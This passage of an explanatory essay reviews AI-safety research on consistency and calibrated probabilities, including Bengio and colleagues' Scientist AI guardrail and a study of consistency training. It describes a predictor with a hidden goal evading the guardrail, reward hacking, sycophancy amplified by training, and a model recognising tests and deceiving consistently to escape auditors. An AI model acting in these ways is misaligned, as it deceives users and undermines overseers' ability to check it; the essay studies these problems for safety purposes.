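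Scientist AI would treat both gardening writers' claims as evidence about one hidden fact, whether the tea works. A user who asks about that fact would get its probability, while a user who asks what a particular writer would say would get a prediction about the writer. If this separation works, it removes the reason an ordinary model answers formal and casual questions differently.

The system can answer in two ways. A direct answer comes from a single pass through the neural network, which is fast but may be incoherent. A composed answer uses a few statements that bear on the question, which a component called the Explainer suggests and the predictor rates for likelihood. Suppose the question is whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and the Explainer suggests that it blocks a certain hormone. The predictor estimates how likely this is, and how likely the drug is to work if it does or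 doesn't block the hormone. The law of total probability then combines these estimates into the composed answer. With many statements, the system samples combinations of true and false and averages the results. When the Explainer accounts for a claim that somebody made, it must also include the hidden statement that the claim is true, so the predictor has to learn about the world as well as about what people say.

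In Potash's tests of seven current models, the answer combined from separate cases was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time. Training is expected to bring the two answers together, but this hasn't yet been shown.

Bengio and colleagues specify several essential parts only as requirements. They say what the labelling program must achieve but don't supply an algorithm. They require a training objective that is zero only when the predictor matches *P*ₙ, but leave the choice of a practical one open. They also assume that training will bring the predictor close to *P*ₙ on the questions people will ask, and that the predictor will understand factual statements in fields where the data contain almost nothing but claims. They accept that the exact posterior is usually impossible to compute, so the real predictor will always be somewhat incoherent.

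### The safety argument

Bengio and colleagues want honest probabilities mainly for safety. They worry that a model trained to please people or achieve results may develop goals of its own. Their predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, and training would never reward or penalise it for what happens after someone acts on its answers. A separate guardrail would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase were too large.

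A dangerous predictor would have to get past this guardrail by underestimating the risk in many related cases. The central theorem limits how likely training is to produce one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Before training, we can group the possible predictors by their distance from the target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

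The main objection is that the theorem doesn't show that either number is small. Nobody can currently calculate them, and Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments that they are small. To illustrate how small *R* might be, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the mistakes of a predictor with a hidden goal would share a cause, so the calculation is of little use in the case that matters most. Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and reply that training gives no signal towards such a goal.

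That reply gives a reason to prefer this kind of training to one that rewards results, but it isn't a guarantee. A predictor's network might also hold information that never appears in its statements, and the paper reports only a partial solution to this problem. Experiments could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

### When consistency makes things worse

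The collapsed runs in Dragonevskiy's experiment show that a model can become consistent by becoming uninformative or wrong. A model can also look consistent because it is overconfident. If it gives a claim a probability of 0.99 and its negation 0.01, the two sum to 1 whether or not it has any reason for its confidence. Before Dragonevskiy trained it, Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent within one question format, but it was also nearly certain of most answers, including those about invented people and objects. The smaller SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be. A coherence score alone can't distinguish these two kinds of confidence.

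Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani tested seven ways of training models to give similar outputs to related prompts or on repeated attempts. They used 108 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they had first trained to misbehave in one of four ways. The consistency training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. It also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. But it amplified other faults, especially sycophancy.

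Suppose a method trains a model towards its own most common answer. The training will tend to remove cheating if the model cheats in 20% of its attempts, but if it flatters users in 80% of them, the training will tend to make it flatter them every time. Africa and Mani similarly conclude that the effect depends on which behaviours stay stable across the variations used in training. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

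The result depends on which answers are compared. A method that compares repeated answers to the same prompt does nothing to discourage flattery if the prompt invites it, whereas the objective that Pres and colleagues suggest compares replies to users with opposite opinions. The faults of the models in the study were also induced artificially, and other language models judged much of their behaviour, so the size of the effect in ordinary models is unknown. The blog post *Two more methods for consistency training*, on work that Africa supervised, reports that one method made models more resistant to several kinds of manipulation and reduced bad behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Methods that enforced similar internal states sometimes failed completely or suppressed harmless behaviour along with the harmful kind.

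Pres and colleagues discuss a more speculative danger. A model under pressure to behave the same way everywhere might develop a stable representation of itself and its situation because that is efficient. This could help a model with bad aims recognise when people are testing it. Pres and colleagues answer that a consistent model should be easier to check, because it would have to keep up any deception across a wide range of questions. That is a fair point about a model that deceives clumsily, but one that deceives consistently would leave fewer contradictions for an auditor to find.
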